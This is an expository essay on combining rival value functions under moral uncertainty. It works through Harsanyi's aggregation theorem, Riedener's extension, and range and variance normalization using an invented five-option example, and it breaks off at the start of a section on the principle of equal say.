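# Fixing the weights when aggregating candidate value functions

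## What Harsanyi's theorem settles and what it leaves open

Aggregating value functions means combining several measures of how good outcomes are into a single measure that can guide a choice. This is needed when someone has to act while unsure which measure is right. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) gives the case of Raphael, who has one pill and can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey, Baldwin. Raphael does not know whether an animal's pain counts as much as a person's, and the answer determines who should get the pill. An engineer who has several formulas for what a robot ought to achieve, and is unsure which is right, faces much the same problem.

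A *candidate value function* is one of several rival functions that might be the right measure of value. It may be a moral theory's scores for the options or a hypothesis about what a machine ought to maximize. An agent's *credence* in a candidate is the probability the agent gives to its being the right one. An obvious way to combine candidates is to multiply each by a positive number, its *weight*, and add the results. A family of theorems originating with the economist John Harsanyi gives reasons for combining them this way. The theorems do not determine the weights, and different weights can lead to opposite choices from the same facts.

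In an invented example, an agent has five options and two candidate value functions. R measures how well an option keeps the agent's commitments, and W measures welfare. The agent has credence 0.4 in R and 0.6 in W.

| Option | R (commitments) | W (welfare) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 18 | 12 |
| C | 15 | 24 |
| D | 0 | 60 |
| E | 2 | -140 |

Option A keeps the commitments best but doesn't improve welfare. D improves welfare the most but abandons the commitments, and B and C fall in between. E is disastrous for welfare and keeps hardly any of the commitments.

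### The theorem and its axioms

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns a society whose members each have preferences, and a moral observer who has preferences about the society as a whole. Harsanyi asked how the observer's preferences must depend on the members'. All of these preferences are over lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, state a strong form of the theorem with three axioms. The axioms also apply to the agent with R and W if candidate value functions replace the members and the aggregate replaces the observer.

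The expected utility axiom requires each individual ranking and the aggregate ranking to obey the standard theory of choice under risk. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists its four components. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as S, then P is at least as good as S. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which is better. Continuity excludes infinitely large differences: if P is better than Q and Q is better than S, then some mixture of P and S is better than Q, and some other mixture of them is worse. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a numerical function represents any ranking that meets these conditions. One lottery ranks above another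 exactly when its expected score, the average of its outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities, is higher. The function has no natural unit or zero, because multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant (a *positive affine transformation*) does not change how it ranks lotteries.

If every candidate ranks one lottery at least as high as another, strong Pareto (the *Pareto condition*) requires the aggregate to do the same, and to rank it strictly higher if any candidate does. In the example, this rules out E, which both R and W rank below A, B and C. Harsanyi's proof used a weaker version, which covers only the case where everyone is indifferent, though Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that he suggested the strong version in a footnote. As d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, the weak version allows zero and negative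 weights, so an improvement for one person might count for nothing or count against an option.

The remaining axiom, independent prospects, requires that for each candidate there is a pair of lotteries to which it gives different expected scores and every other candidate gives equal ones. R and W satisfy this. W gives an expected score of 12 to both B and a fair coin toss between A and C, while R gives B 18 and the toss 17.5. If the coin is biased so that A comes up 60 per cent of the time, R gives both 18, while W gives B 12 and the toss 9.6. The axiom would fail if the agent had also listed a third candidate that was W with every score doubled. A weight of 3 on W and -1 on the copy would then give the same aggregate as a weight of 1 on W alone. Karni and Weymark note that without independent prospects the aggregate is still a weighted sum, but its weights are no longer unique and need not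 all be positive.

From these axioms it follows that, for any von Neumann–Morgenstern functions V₁ to Vₙ that represent the candidates and any V₀ that represents the aggregate,

V₀(p) = w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p) + c

for every lottery p, where the weights w are positive and unique and c is a constant. The uniqueness holds for the functions one has picked. Pick others that represent the same rankings and the weights change to match.

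### Why the aggregate has to be a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. In their example, Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann likes apples somewhat, and Bob likes strawberries somewhat. The moral scale runs from 0 (coconuts for both) to 1 (bananas for both).

One coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and gives them both coconuts on tails. A second toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Ann has the same even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has the same even chance of a strawberry, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. The moral ranking also works by expected scores. If coconuts for both score zero, half the score of "apple and strawberry" must therefore equal half the score of "apple and coconut" plus half the score of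 "coconut and strawberry". So the score of good fruit for both is the sum of the scores of good fruit for each alone.

The remaining question is one of scale. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Let w be the moral score of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has a moral score of aw. If s and v are the corresponding numbers for Bob, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has a moral score of aw + sv.

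Ann's weight w is thus the moral score of the outcome in which she gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut. The axioms require w to lie between 0 and 1, and they make Bob's weight v equal to 1 − w, because the outcome in which both get bananas scores 1. They do not narrow w any further, so moral rankings with w = 0.01 and w = 0.99 both satisfy all of them.

### Which option wins at each exchange rate

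Multiplying the weights on R and W by the same positive number does not change the order of the totals, so only the ratio of the weights matters. The *exchange rate*, λ, is the weight on W divided by the weight on R, with both functions in the units of the table. An option's total is then its R score plus λ times its W score.

| Option | Total | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | λ is below 1/6 |
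| B | 18 + 12λ | λ is between 1/6 and 1/4 |
| C | 15 + 24λ | λ is between 1/4 and 5/12 |
| D | 60λ | λ is above 5/12 |
| E | 2 − 140λ | never |

Moving from A to B gives up 2 units of R for 12 of W, which is worthwhile once λ exceeds 2/12. Moving from B to C gives up 3 units of R for another 12 of W, which is worthwhile above 3/12. Moving from C to D gives up 15 for 36, so the threshold is 5/12. Each step gives up more R per unit of W than the one before, so each of the four options is best for some range of λ. All four lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options and lotteries for which no alternative does better by one candidate's measure without doing worse by another's. Harsanyi's axioms permit every positive λ, so they eliminate only one of the five options, which hardly anyone would have chosen anyway.

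### Why a credence of 0.6 is not yet a weight

One appealing choice is to use the credences as weights. With R multiplied by 0.4 and W by 0.6, A scores 8, B 14.4, C 20.4, D 36 and E -83.2, so D wins easily. The exchange rate is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 units of R per unit of W.

Dividing all of W's scores by ten puts them in a larger unit but, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern result, leaves W's ranking of lotteries unchanged. The five scores become 0, 1.2, 2.4, 6 and -14, and the credence-weighted totals become 8 for A, 7.92 for B, 7.44 for C, 3.6 for D and -7.6 for E. A now wins, although the agent has learned nothing about welfare or commitments and has not changed any credence. Dividing by 7.5 would have led to B, and dividing by 5 to C. Adding a constant to W does not affect the choice, since every option's total changes by the same amount.

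In general, if p is the credence in W, 1 − p the credence in R, and k the number by which one multiplies W's original scores, the exchange rate is

λ = k × p/(1 − p).

Credence affects the choice in this formula. With k at one tenth, raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 raises λ from 0.15 to about 0.23 and changes the choice from A to B. But no credence strictly between 0 and 1 can settle the choice alone. An agent with only 1 per cent credence in W would still choose D if it recorded W's scores in a unit a hundred times smaller. A change in weight can also offset a change in unit, since multiplying W by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves every total the same.

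The problem arises for actual moral theories as well as invented tables. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* illustrates it with two well-known views in population ethics. Halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population is wrong according to average utilitarianism, which measures a world by its average wellbeing, but required according to total utilitarianism, which measures it by the sum. Weighing the two views by credence requires knowing whether the loss on the average view is larger than the gain on the total view, which neither view specifies.

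AI researchers have met the same gap in designing systems to serve several people. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves that choosing fixed weights is not enough to settle whose values a powerful machine should serve when the people hold different beliefs about the world. An arrangement that all of them would accept in advance shifts priority over time toward those whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observes. If their beliefs agree, the weights stay fixed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) stresses that in Harsanyi's setting the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. The discussion under a forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, about an AI that would act on everyone's preferences at once, shows how much room this leaves. The post leaves the weights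 as unspecified numbers. When a commenter brings up the "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility out of resources than anyone else, the reply is that one can multiply the monster's function by a small coefficient. The axioms allow this, but they would also allow a large coefficient.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts it, a decision-maker behind a veil of ignorance should assign the same probability to becoming each person, and so should weigh all of them equally. One could apply the argument to rival theories by replacing the equal chances with credences. But this would supply only the probabilities, which the agent in the example already has. A person behind the veil still has to place Ann's apple and Bob's strawberry on one scale before averaging them.

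### Riedener's theorem for rival theories of value

Riedener's book applies Harsanyi's reasoning to axiologies, which are theories of what is good and how good it is, instead of to people. The lotteries run over pairs of a theory and an outcome. For example, a lottery might give a probability of one quarter to each of four cases: theory 1 is true and an animal suffers, theory 1 is true and a person suffers, and the same two outcomes with theory 2 true. The ranking orders lotteries from better to worse in light of the agent's uncertainty about value. It has to cover some strange ones, such as pressing a demon's button that helps an animal if one theory is true and a human being if another is. It also has to compare lotteries that give the theories different probabilities, although nobody could ever face a choice between them.

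Riedener proves that if each theory's ranking and the overall ranking satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the overall ranking also satisfies the Pareto condition, then there is a function u(i, x), the value of outcome x on theory i, whose expected value reproduces both the overall ranking and each theory's ranking. Harsanyi's formula combines the credence in a theory and the unit of its value scale into a single weight. Riedener's result separates the theories' probabilities from their values, and Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) includes a version in which each theory's probability is an explicit factor.

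The theorem rules out several approaches. Some philosophers hold that an agent should follow the theory in which it has most credence, a view known as My Favourite Theory. If that theory is indifferent between two options and another theory is not, the view treats the options as equally good and so violates the Pareto condition. Letting the other theories break such ties fixes this but violates continuity, as Riedener shows in the article. Caution about value violates independence. Suppose an agent has credence one half in each of two theories and ranks options by averaging the square roots of their expected values on the two theories. Option x is worth 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, while option y is worth 30 and 0. Then x scores 2.78, y scores 2.74, and a coin toss between them scores 3.9. But if x is better than y, independence requires x to be better than the coin toss too.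 Anyone who thinks that tossing a coin can be the better compromise between theories therefore has to give up independence for the aggregate.

Critics of Harsanyi have also attacked the Pareto condition, but it seems easier to defend when applied to theories instead of people. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve compare 20 units of good for each of two people with a lottery that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. Each person expects 20.5 from the lottery, so the Pareto condition favours it, while an egalitarian may well prefer the certain equality. Riedener finds no plausible counterpart to this objection for theories. The kind of caution that would violate the condition would also make an agent who is *certain* of one theory choose a sure 20 over an even chance of 10 or 31, even though that theory ranks the gamble higher.

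The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation of the whole function. One may multiply all the theories' values by the same positive number and add the same constant to all, but one may not multiply W by ten and leave R alone. In a sense this supplies the missing exchange rate, but the rate belongs to an overall ranking that somebody has already given. Suppose two agents both have credence 0.6 in W, but one chooses A and the other D. If both have complete rankings that satisfy the axioms, the theorem gives each of them a unique u with a different rate, and no ground for calling either agent mistaken. A person's judgements about trade-offs could therefore reveal weights, provided the person has such judgements. Riedener defines a comparison of value between theories as whatever the overall ranking implies, and he grants that this definition does not show which comparisons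 hold or what makes them hold.

Riedener's further arguments only slightly narrow the range of possible exchange rates between theories. Someone might have 99 per cent credence in a theory on which all welfare counts and 1 per cent in one on which only human welfare does, and have to choose between sparing a million mammals a life of agony and sparing one person a hangnail. Riedener thinks it is obviously better to spare the mammals, so some comparisons between theories must hold. That seems right, but such a judgement only puts a bound on the exchange rate. He also proposes that norms of good reasoning can ground comparisons. One such norm, which favours simpler distributions of credence, would make pleasure equally valuable on a theory that counts only pleasure and on one that counts pleasure and beauty. R and W have no content in common, so the norm gives them no shared unit.

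### Do the numbers measure value?

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether the numbers being summed measure welfare. The expected utility axioms constrain a ranking of lotteries, and any increasing transformation of a von Neumann–Morgenstern function ranks the lotteries in the same way. Suppose the true amounts of welfare in A, B, C and D are 0, 144, 576 and 3600, and W's scores are their square roots. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected W is then cautious about welfare, so a weighted sum of R and W adds up numbers that partly reflect that caution, not amounts of welfare. This was a serious objection for Harsanyi because he wanted to derive utilitarianism, which holds that the goodness of a state of affairs is the sum of people's well-being. The critics saw no argument that the quantities summed in his theorem are amounts of well-being.

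Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that the word "well-being" did not pick out one precise quantity before decision theory, so when Harsanyi measured well-being by attitudes to risk, he was making a vague term precise in one of several admissible ways, not confusing two quantities. Riedener does the same for theories of value, and openly calls it a choice of definition.

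Greaves separates this dispute from the question of how one person's well-being compares with another's, and the distinction matters for the agent with R and W. If she is right, the table's scores measure amounts of commitment-keeping and welfare as well as anything could. The agent can then say that, by W, the step from C to D (36 units) is worth three times the step from B to C (12 units). This doesn't settle how much either step is worth in units of R.

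### Weights that depend on the functions

Sen also demanded that an axiomatic case for utilitarianism determine the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply, a demand that Mongin (1994) quotes and tries to meet in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. The 1955 theorem takes one set of rankings as given and yields weights for that set. If the agent in the example revised W so that D scored 50 instead of 60, the theorem would again yield positive weights, but they need not be related to the old ones. The axioms would allow an exchange rate of 0.3 before the revision and 3 after it.

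Mongin's remedy is to look for a rule that takes any set of von Neumann–Morgenstern functions and returns an aggregate ranking. He adds to Harsanyi's conditions the requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on the scores of those two options. He then proves that the same list of weights, unique up to a common factor, works for every set of functions. D'Aspremont and Mongin make the weights equal by using an anonymity condition, under which it makes no difference who has which level of utility.

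This answers Sen, but it relies on an assumption that the agent with R and W cannot make. D'Aspremont and Mongin spell out that a rule with constant weights requires differences in utility to be comparable from one individual to the next. Without a common unit, constant weights make the decision depend on the arbitrary scale used for each function. Such a rule may choose D for W and A for W divided by ten, or the reverse, although both functions represent the same ranking. To avoid this, the weight has to vary with the function, so that W divided by ten receives ten times the weight of W. D'Aspremont and Mongin do not regard a formula with such weights as utilitarianism. Their objection is fair if utilitarianism is the goal, but an agent who only wants a defensible compromise between R and W need not share it.

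A *normalization* is a rule that picks one scale for each candidate value function so that the functions can be added. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, which differ in which feature of a function they equalize and in how many decisions they take into account. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* borrows two terms from Sen for the second difference. A *narrow* normalization uses only the options in the present decision, here the five rows of the table. A *broad* one uses all the decisions the agent might face, and the paper's preferred version averages over them, weighting each by the agent's prior probability of facing it. The paper proves that every narrow method of the statistical kind can produce cycles, recommending X when the choice is between X and Y, Y when it is between Y and Z, and Z when it is between Z and X. Broad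 normalization is meant to avoid this, but it requires a probability for every set of options that might come up, and the agent with the table has only the one set.

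## Giving every value function the same range

*Range normalization* rescales each candidate value function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best option scores 1, with the others in proportion between them. The agent then multiplies each rescaled function by its credence and adds the results. For a candidate V, the rescaled score of an option x is

(V(x) − min V) / (max V − min V),

where min V and max V are the lowest and highest scores that V gives to any option. The subtraction cancels any constant that someone adds to V, and the division cancels any change of unit, so recording W's scores in a larger unit no longer alters the choice. A candidate that scores all options the same would make the formula divide by zero, but it has no bearing on the choice and the agent can leave it out.

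In the example, R runs from 0 to 20 and W from -140 to 60.

| Option | R rescaled | W rescaled | 0.4 × R + 0.6 × W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.820 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.792 |
| D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.600 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.040 |

A beats B by only 0.004. In the original units, the exchange rate is the ratio of the credences times the ratio of the ranges, 1.5 × 20/200 = 0.15, which is just below the 1/6 at which B overtakes A.

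### From the zero-one rule to moral theories

When the functions represent people's preferences, economists call this the zero-one rule. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived a version with equal weights for everybody from weakened forms of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. That version is now usually known by the paper's title. Range voting works in much the same way. Each voter gives everyone standing for election a score between, say, 0 and 10, and the highest total wins.

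Ted Lockhart applied the idea to moral theories in 2000. Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) examine in *Moral Uncertainty*, an agent assigns the best available action the same degree of rightness on every theory, and does the same for the worst. In their example, two theories have equal credence, and three options score 10, 9 and 0 on one and 0, 90 and 100 on the other. Without rescaling, the last option wins with an average of 50, against 49.5 for the middle one. After rescaling, the middle option wins by 0.9 to 0.5, because it is close to the best option on both theories. Lockhart defended the principle as a form of fair competition, comparable to counting every vote equally however strongly the voters feel.

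### Where the equal weights come from

Harsanyi's axioms permit any positive weights, so a case for range normalization needs at least one more premise. Karni and Weymark use a premise about conflicts between two people, which relies on a measure of how strongly each person prefers one lottery to another.

To measure this, Karni and Weymark find, for each option, the gamble between a person's best and worst outcomes that the person ranks level with it. The option's score is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. In R's ranking, B is as good as a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of D, so the table gives it a score of 0.90. In W's ranking, B is as good as a 76 per cent chance of D and a 24 per cent chance of E, so its score there is 0.76. The strength of a preference is the difference between the two options' scores, which is 0.10 for R's preference for A over B and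 0.06 for W's preference for B over A.

Under the impartiality axiom, if one person prefers p to q, another prefers q to p equally strongly, and everybody else is indifferent, then p and q are equally good overall. For R and W, this means that D has to be exactly as good as a gamble with a 56.25 per cent chance of A and a 43.75 per cent chance of E, because R prefers the gamble with a strength of about 0.606 and W prefers D equally strongly.

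By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate is a weighted sum of the rescaled functions. If it is indifferent in this conflict, then 0.606 times the weight on R equals 0.606 times the weight on W, so the weights are equal. With more than two people, the independent prospects condition ensures that every pair has such a conflict. One can construct it by taking two lotteries that differ only for the first person and two that differ only for the second, shrinking the larger difference by mixing until both are the same size, and tossing a coin to decide which person gains or loses.

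The result depends on the measure of strength, which Karni and Weymark acknowledge is a normative choice. An agent who used another unit, such as the standard deviation of each candidate's scores, could accept the same axiom and repeat the same proof, but would end up with equal weights on differently scaled functions. Karni and Weymark offer three arguments for their measure and concede that all three are contentious: that a difference in probability is a natural measure of intensity, that it makes expected scores easy to compute, and that two equally strong claims stay equally strong when one mixes the lotteries. The last two would hold for any von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, whatever its unit, so they do not favour the range in particular. Karni and Weymark's postulate that everyone counts as having the same capacity for satisfaction, which they take from the economist Lionel Robbins, does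 favour it. This postulate has an obvious egalitarian appeal for people, but a moral theory has no capacity for satisfaction. Applied to R and W, the postulate could only mean that the gap between best and worst matters equally on both, which is what the agent was trying to find out.

Other derivations start from how a rule responds when preferences change. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, study the rate at which a planner trades one person's chance of their best outcome for another's. They assume that this rate depends only on the two people's preferences, that it is unaffected by changes in options that everyone ranks equal to some lottery over the rest, and that the planner treats all people alike. Together, these assumptions imply a rate of one for one. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo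 present the axioms as a description of a planner's choices and do not argue that anyone ought to choose this way. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, replaces the assumption about pairs with a Pareto condition for groups. (Börgers and Choo found errors in the published proof and do not know whether it can be repaired.) Dhillon remarks that the argument begins with no way of comparing people and ends with full comparability, and that if one axiom is responsible, it must be anonymity, the requirement that swapping people's preferences changes nothing. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, extends the rule to people who disagree about probabilities by averaging their beliefs and adding their rescaled functions.

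All of these results give every person the same weight, but the agent has credences of 0.4 in R and 0.6 in W. We can represent these credences by a committee of five, in which two members rank lotteries as R does and three as W does. Equal weights on the members then give R and W weights in the ratio 2 to 3. Because some members have identical rankings, the committee violates independent prospects, and Karni and Weymark's proof does not apply. A theorem in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) allows members with identical rankings. For a committee of five, it requires at least 14 conceivable options, though any particular choice may involve fewer.

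### What happens when E disappears

Nobody would choose E. If the agent removes it, R still runs from 0 to 20, but W now runs only from 0 to 60. The totals become 0.40 for A, 0.48 for B, 0.54 for C and 0.60 for D. The exchange rate rises from 0.15 to 0.5, and the choice changes from the option best for commitments to the option best for welfare.

The winner depends on the score that W gives to E. A wins if the score is below -120, B if it is between -120 and -60, C if it is between -60 and -12, and D if it is above -12. Anyone who can add a bad enough option can therefore influence which of the other four the agent picks, because the bad option reduces W's weight.

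An *irrelevant alternative* is an option, like E, that is not chosen but whose presence may change which other option is chosen. Arrow objected to the zero-one rule on this ground in 1951, calling it "extremely unsatisfactory", as Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) recall in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. Karni and Weymark also consider such reversals a drawback of the rule they axiomatize.

Dhillon and Mertens deliberately give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. In its standard form, the condition says that the ranking of two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose the agent looks only at A and B, and R ranks A higher while W ranks B higher. The two rankings don't show which preference is stronger. Dhillon and Mertens argue that judging one person's preference to be stronger than another's requires comparisons with other options, so anyone who wants to take strength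 of preference into account must let those options affect the ranking.

In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from David Pearce, five children face two outcomes. In one, four of them get 1001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. In the other, those four get 1000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five prefer the extra toy, and a rule based only on these two outcomes treats this like an ordinary majority. The example then adds four conceivable but unavailable outcomes, in each of which one of the first four children dies and the others get 1001 toys. Each child's scale now runs from death to 1001 toys, so the last toy is worth almost nothing and saving the fifth child clearly wins.

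Peitler and Schlag separate two ways of using such information. In the first, the ranking of available options may depend on which options are available, but not on anything about unavailable ones. With their other axioms, this gives range normalization over the current list, the narrow version. In the second, the ranking stays the same whatever is available, but may depend on preferences about unavailable options. This gives range normalization over everything that could conceivably be available, one form of the broad version. Even in the narrow version, some changes to the list have no effect. Removing B or C would leave both ranges unchanged, since for each candidate some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good as the one removed. No lottery over A, B, C and D is as bad for welfare as E, so the axioms allow removing E to matter.

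The narrow version is hard to defend as a measure of strength. With just two options, it gives each candidate's top option a 1 and the other a 0, so the agent chooses the option whose supporting candidates have more total credence. It would choose B over A, C over A and D over A by 0.6 to 0.4 each time, whatever the sizes of the gaps. With three theories, this majority voting can produce the cycles to which narrow methods are prone. Suppose an agent has credence one third in each of three theories, which rank options X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. It would pay a small fee to swap X for Z, another to swap Z for Y, and a third to get X back, since two of the three theories favour each swap. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, raises four objections to Lockhart's principle: it can lead to dominated courses of action, it lets the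 ranking of two actions depend on what else is available, it can assign inconsistent values, and it is arbitrary.

As a compromise, Gonczarowski and Segev measure each range over only the Pareto frontier. E is not on the frontier, so the agent would choose D whether or not E is available. Their axioms also treat all people alike, and with equal weights in place of the credences, the same ranges would select C. Restricting the ranges removes the influence of dominated options, but a terrible option can still affect the choice if it is on the frontier. For example, an option with 21 units of R and -140 of W would be on the frontier because no other option scores as high on R. Adding it would stretch W's range back to 200 and lower the exchange rate to about 0.16. A would then win again, even though the added option ranks last among the undominated ones.

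### Sophie and the murderer at the door

The broad version protects the agent from changes in the list, because outcomes as bad as E are conceivable whether or not they are available today. It also allows some decisions to matter more than others under a given theory. But it can give enormous influence to a theory that divides options into only two classes, as a case in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows.

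Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save the four relatives in her house by lying. Suppose that a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as -1, so the utilitarian range is 20 billion units. Saving her relatives then raises the rescaled utilitarian score by 4 divided by 20 billion, or 0.0000000002. The absolutist theory puts every lie at 0 and everything else at 1, so lying loses the whole range. Weighted by credence, the loss is 0.01 and the gain is about 0.0000000002, a ratio of roughly 50 million to one.

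Sophie should therefore let her family die, and on these figures she may lie only to save more than about 200 million people. Even if her credence in the ban is reduced to 0.000001 per cent, the loss from lying is still about 50 times the gain. The narrow version would let her lie to save her family, by 0.99 to 0.01, but it would also let her lie by the same margin to spare someone a moment's embarrassment.

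One reply is that using the rule need not mean that a lie on one theory is as bad as billions of lives of agony on the other. *Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes several purposes a normalization might have. It might represent how the theories really compare. It might deliberately depart from the true comparison, so that a theory with enormous stakes and very little credence cannot dictate every decision. Or, where there is no true comparison, it might provide a fair settlement between the theories. Sepielli objects that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, the agent should represent it that way. *Moral Uncertainty* accepts this as an objection to treating range as the true comparison. But where no true comparison exists, there is no fact about the stakes to misrepresent, and an agent could still want a method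 that is not biased towards any theory.

That seems a good defence of normalization in general, but it does little to support using the range. A rule that lets a theory with 1 per cent credence prevail in almost every decision about lying is a poor settlement. The range depends only on the two ends of a scale, not on how the options are spread between them. *Statistical normalization methods* derives range from axioms as one of three measures of a function's distance from indifference. The other two are more sensitive to the spread, though range passes some formal tests that variance fails.

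Sophie's utilitarianism also needs its limits for the rule to work. Ordinary total utilitarianism has no best or worst conceivable world, because one can always add another happy or miserable life, so it has no finite range. With limits, the result depends on where they are set, because a theory counts for less in ordinary decisions the more it implies could be at stake in other conceivable ones. If Sophie raised both limits from ten billion lives to ten trillion, each member of her family would count for a thousandth as much as before.

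### Other anchor points

The economist Amartya Sen had already asked why the best and worst options should be the fixed points. One could equally well assign 0 to the worst option and 1 to the sum of all options' scores. If every function covers the same number of options, this equalizes the distance from the worst option to the mean. Sepielli similarly asks why one should not equalize the distance from the mean to the best option. Both raise these alternatives to show that equalizing the range is no better justified, not to recommend them.

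In the example, R has a mean of 11 and W a mean of -8.8. The distance from mean to best is 9 for R and 68.8 for W, and the distance from worst to mean is 11 for R and 131.2 for W. These anchors give the following results, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 throughout.

| Distance set equal | Exchange rate with E | Choice | Exchange rate without E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | 0.150 | A | 0.500 | D |
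| Worst to best on the Pareto frontier | 0.500 | D | 0.500 | D |
| Mean to best | 0.196 | B | 0.281 | C |
| Worst to mean | 0.126 | A | 0.828 | D |

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, favours equalising the distance from mean to best in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, where the options are whole policies for an agent. The mean is the value expected from a randomly chosen policy, and an agent with a single value function is meant to improve on that. Armstrong sees less reason to care about the worst policy, and worries that using it to set the scale encourages extortion.

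A later post, *normalising utility as willingness to pay*, explains both rules by how much a player who cares only about W would give up to make the decision. A nemesis who wants W to be as low as possible would choose E, and the player would give up as much as 200 units of W to decide instead. This amount is the range. If a random draw would otherwise decide, the player would give up at most 68.8 units, which is the distance from mean to best. The second amount is easier to connect with a real choice, since most agents don't face a nemesis.

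Using the mean introduces its own asymmetry, because a value function and its reverse can get different weights. Reversing the sign of W's scores gives 0, -12, -24, -60 and 140. The gaps stay the same size, but the distance from mean to best rises from 68.8 to 131.2, so the reversed function gets little more than half the weight of the original. *Moral Uncertainty* objects to both of the rules that use the mean because of this asymmetry. Equalizing the distance from mean to best favours theories on which most options are nearly as good as the best and a few are terrible. Equalizing the distance from worst to mean favours theories on which most options are nearly as bad as the worst and a few are excellent.

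In the comments on Armstrong's first post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested making one dollar equally valuable on every theory. The agent's behaviour would then depend on choices it actually faces rather than on remote extremes. A theory that places little value on money would receive a huge weight, but Christiano proposed limiting this by replacing the dollar with a small fraction of everything the agent owns. Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar depends only on a function's local behaviour, so two nearly identical functions could receive very different weights.

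Christiano later found a more serious fault, a sign error in his reasoning. Suppose an agent has $100 to divide between two theories with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and each theory values the money spent on its aims by the logarithm of the amount. The agent starts from an even split, where one more dollar has the same value on both theories, so the weights equal the credences and the best division is $60 to $40. At that division, one more dollar is worth more on the theory that received less, and making the dollars equal in value again means reducing that theory's weight. The next division is about $69 to $31, then $77 to $23, and in the limit the theory with 40 per cent credence gets nothing. Christiano still thought the proposal reasonable for value learning, in which a machine works out what people want, but not for moral uncertainty.

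## Giving every value function the same variance

Instead of equalizing ranges, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a scale that depends on every option and not only on the best and the worst. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, they rescale the candidate value functions so that all of them have the same *variance*, which is the average squared distance of a function's scores from their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and the rescaled score of an option x is

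(V(x) − mean of V) / (standard deviation of V).

Statisticians call this a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an option lies above or below the average option. As with the range, the agent then multiplies the rescaled scores by its credences and adds them up.

In the example, R has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 8.34, and W has a mean of -8.8 and a standard deviation of 68.60.

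| Option | R rescaled | W rescaled | 0.4 × R + 0.6 × W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.08 | 0.13 | 0.508 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.518 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.479 |
| D | -1.32 | 1.00 | 0.074 |
| E | -1.08 | -1.91 | -1.579 |

B beats A by about 0.01. The exchange rate is 1.5 × 8.34/68.60 = 0.182, just above the 1/6 at which B overtakes A. With equal ranges it was 0.15, and A won. The rates differ because the two functions have different shapes. R puts three options near the top of its scale and two near the bottom, so its standard deviation is 42 per cent of its range. W puts four options fairly close together and one far below them, so its standard deviation is only 34 per cent of its range. Moving from equal ranges to equal variances therefore reduces R's weight. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) adapts the rule to machines that learn by trial and error.

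### Equal say and the takeover by a tiny credence

The case for equal variances rests on Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's *principle of equal say*, which holds that two candidate value functions should have the same influence over an agent's decisions if the agent has the same credence in both. The principle is vague until someone defines influence.

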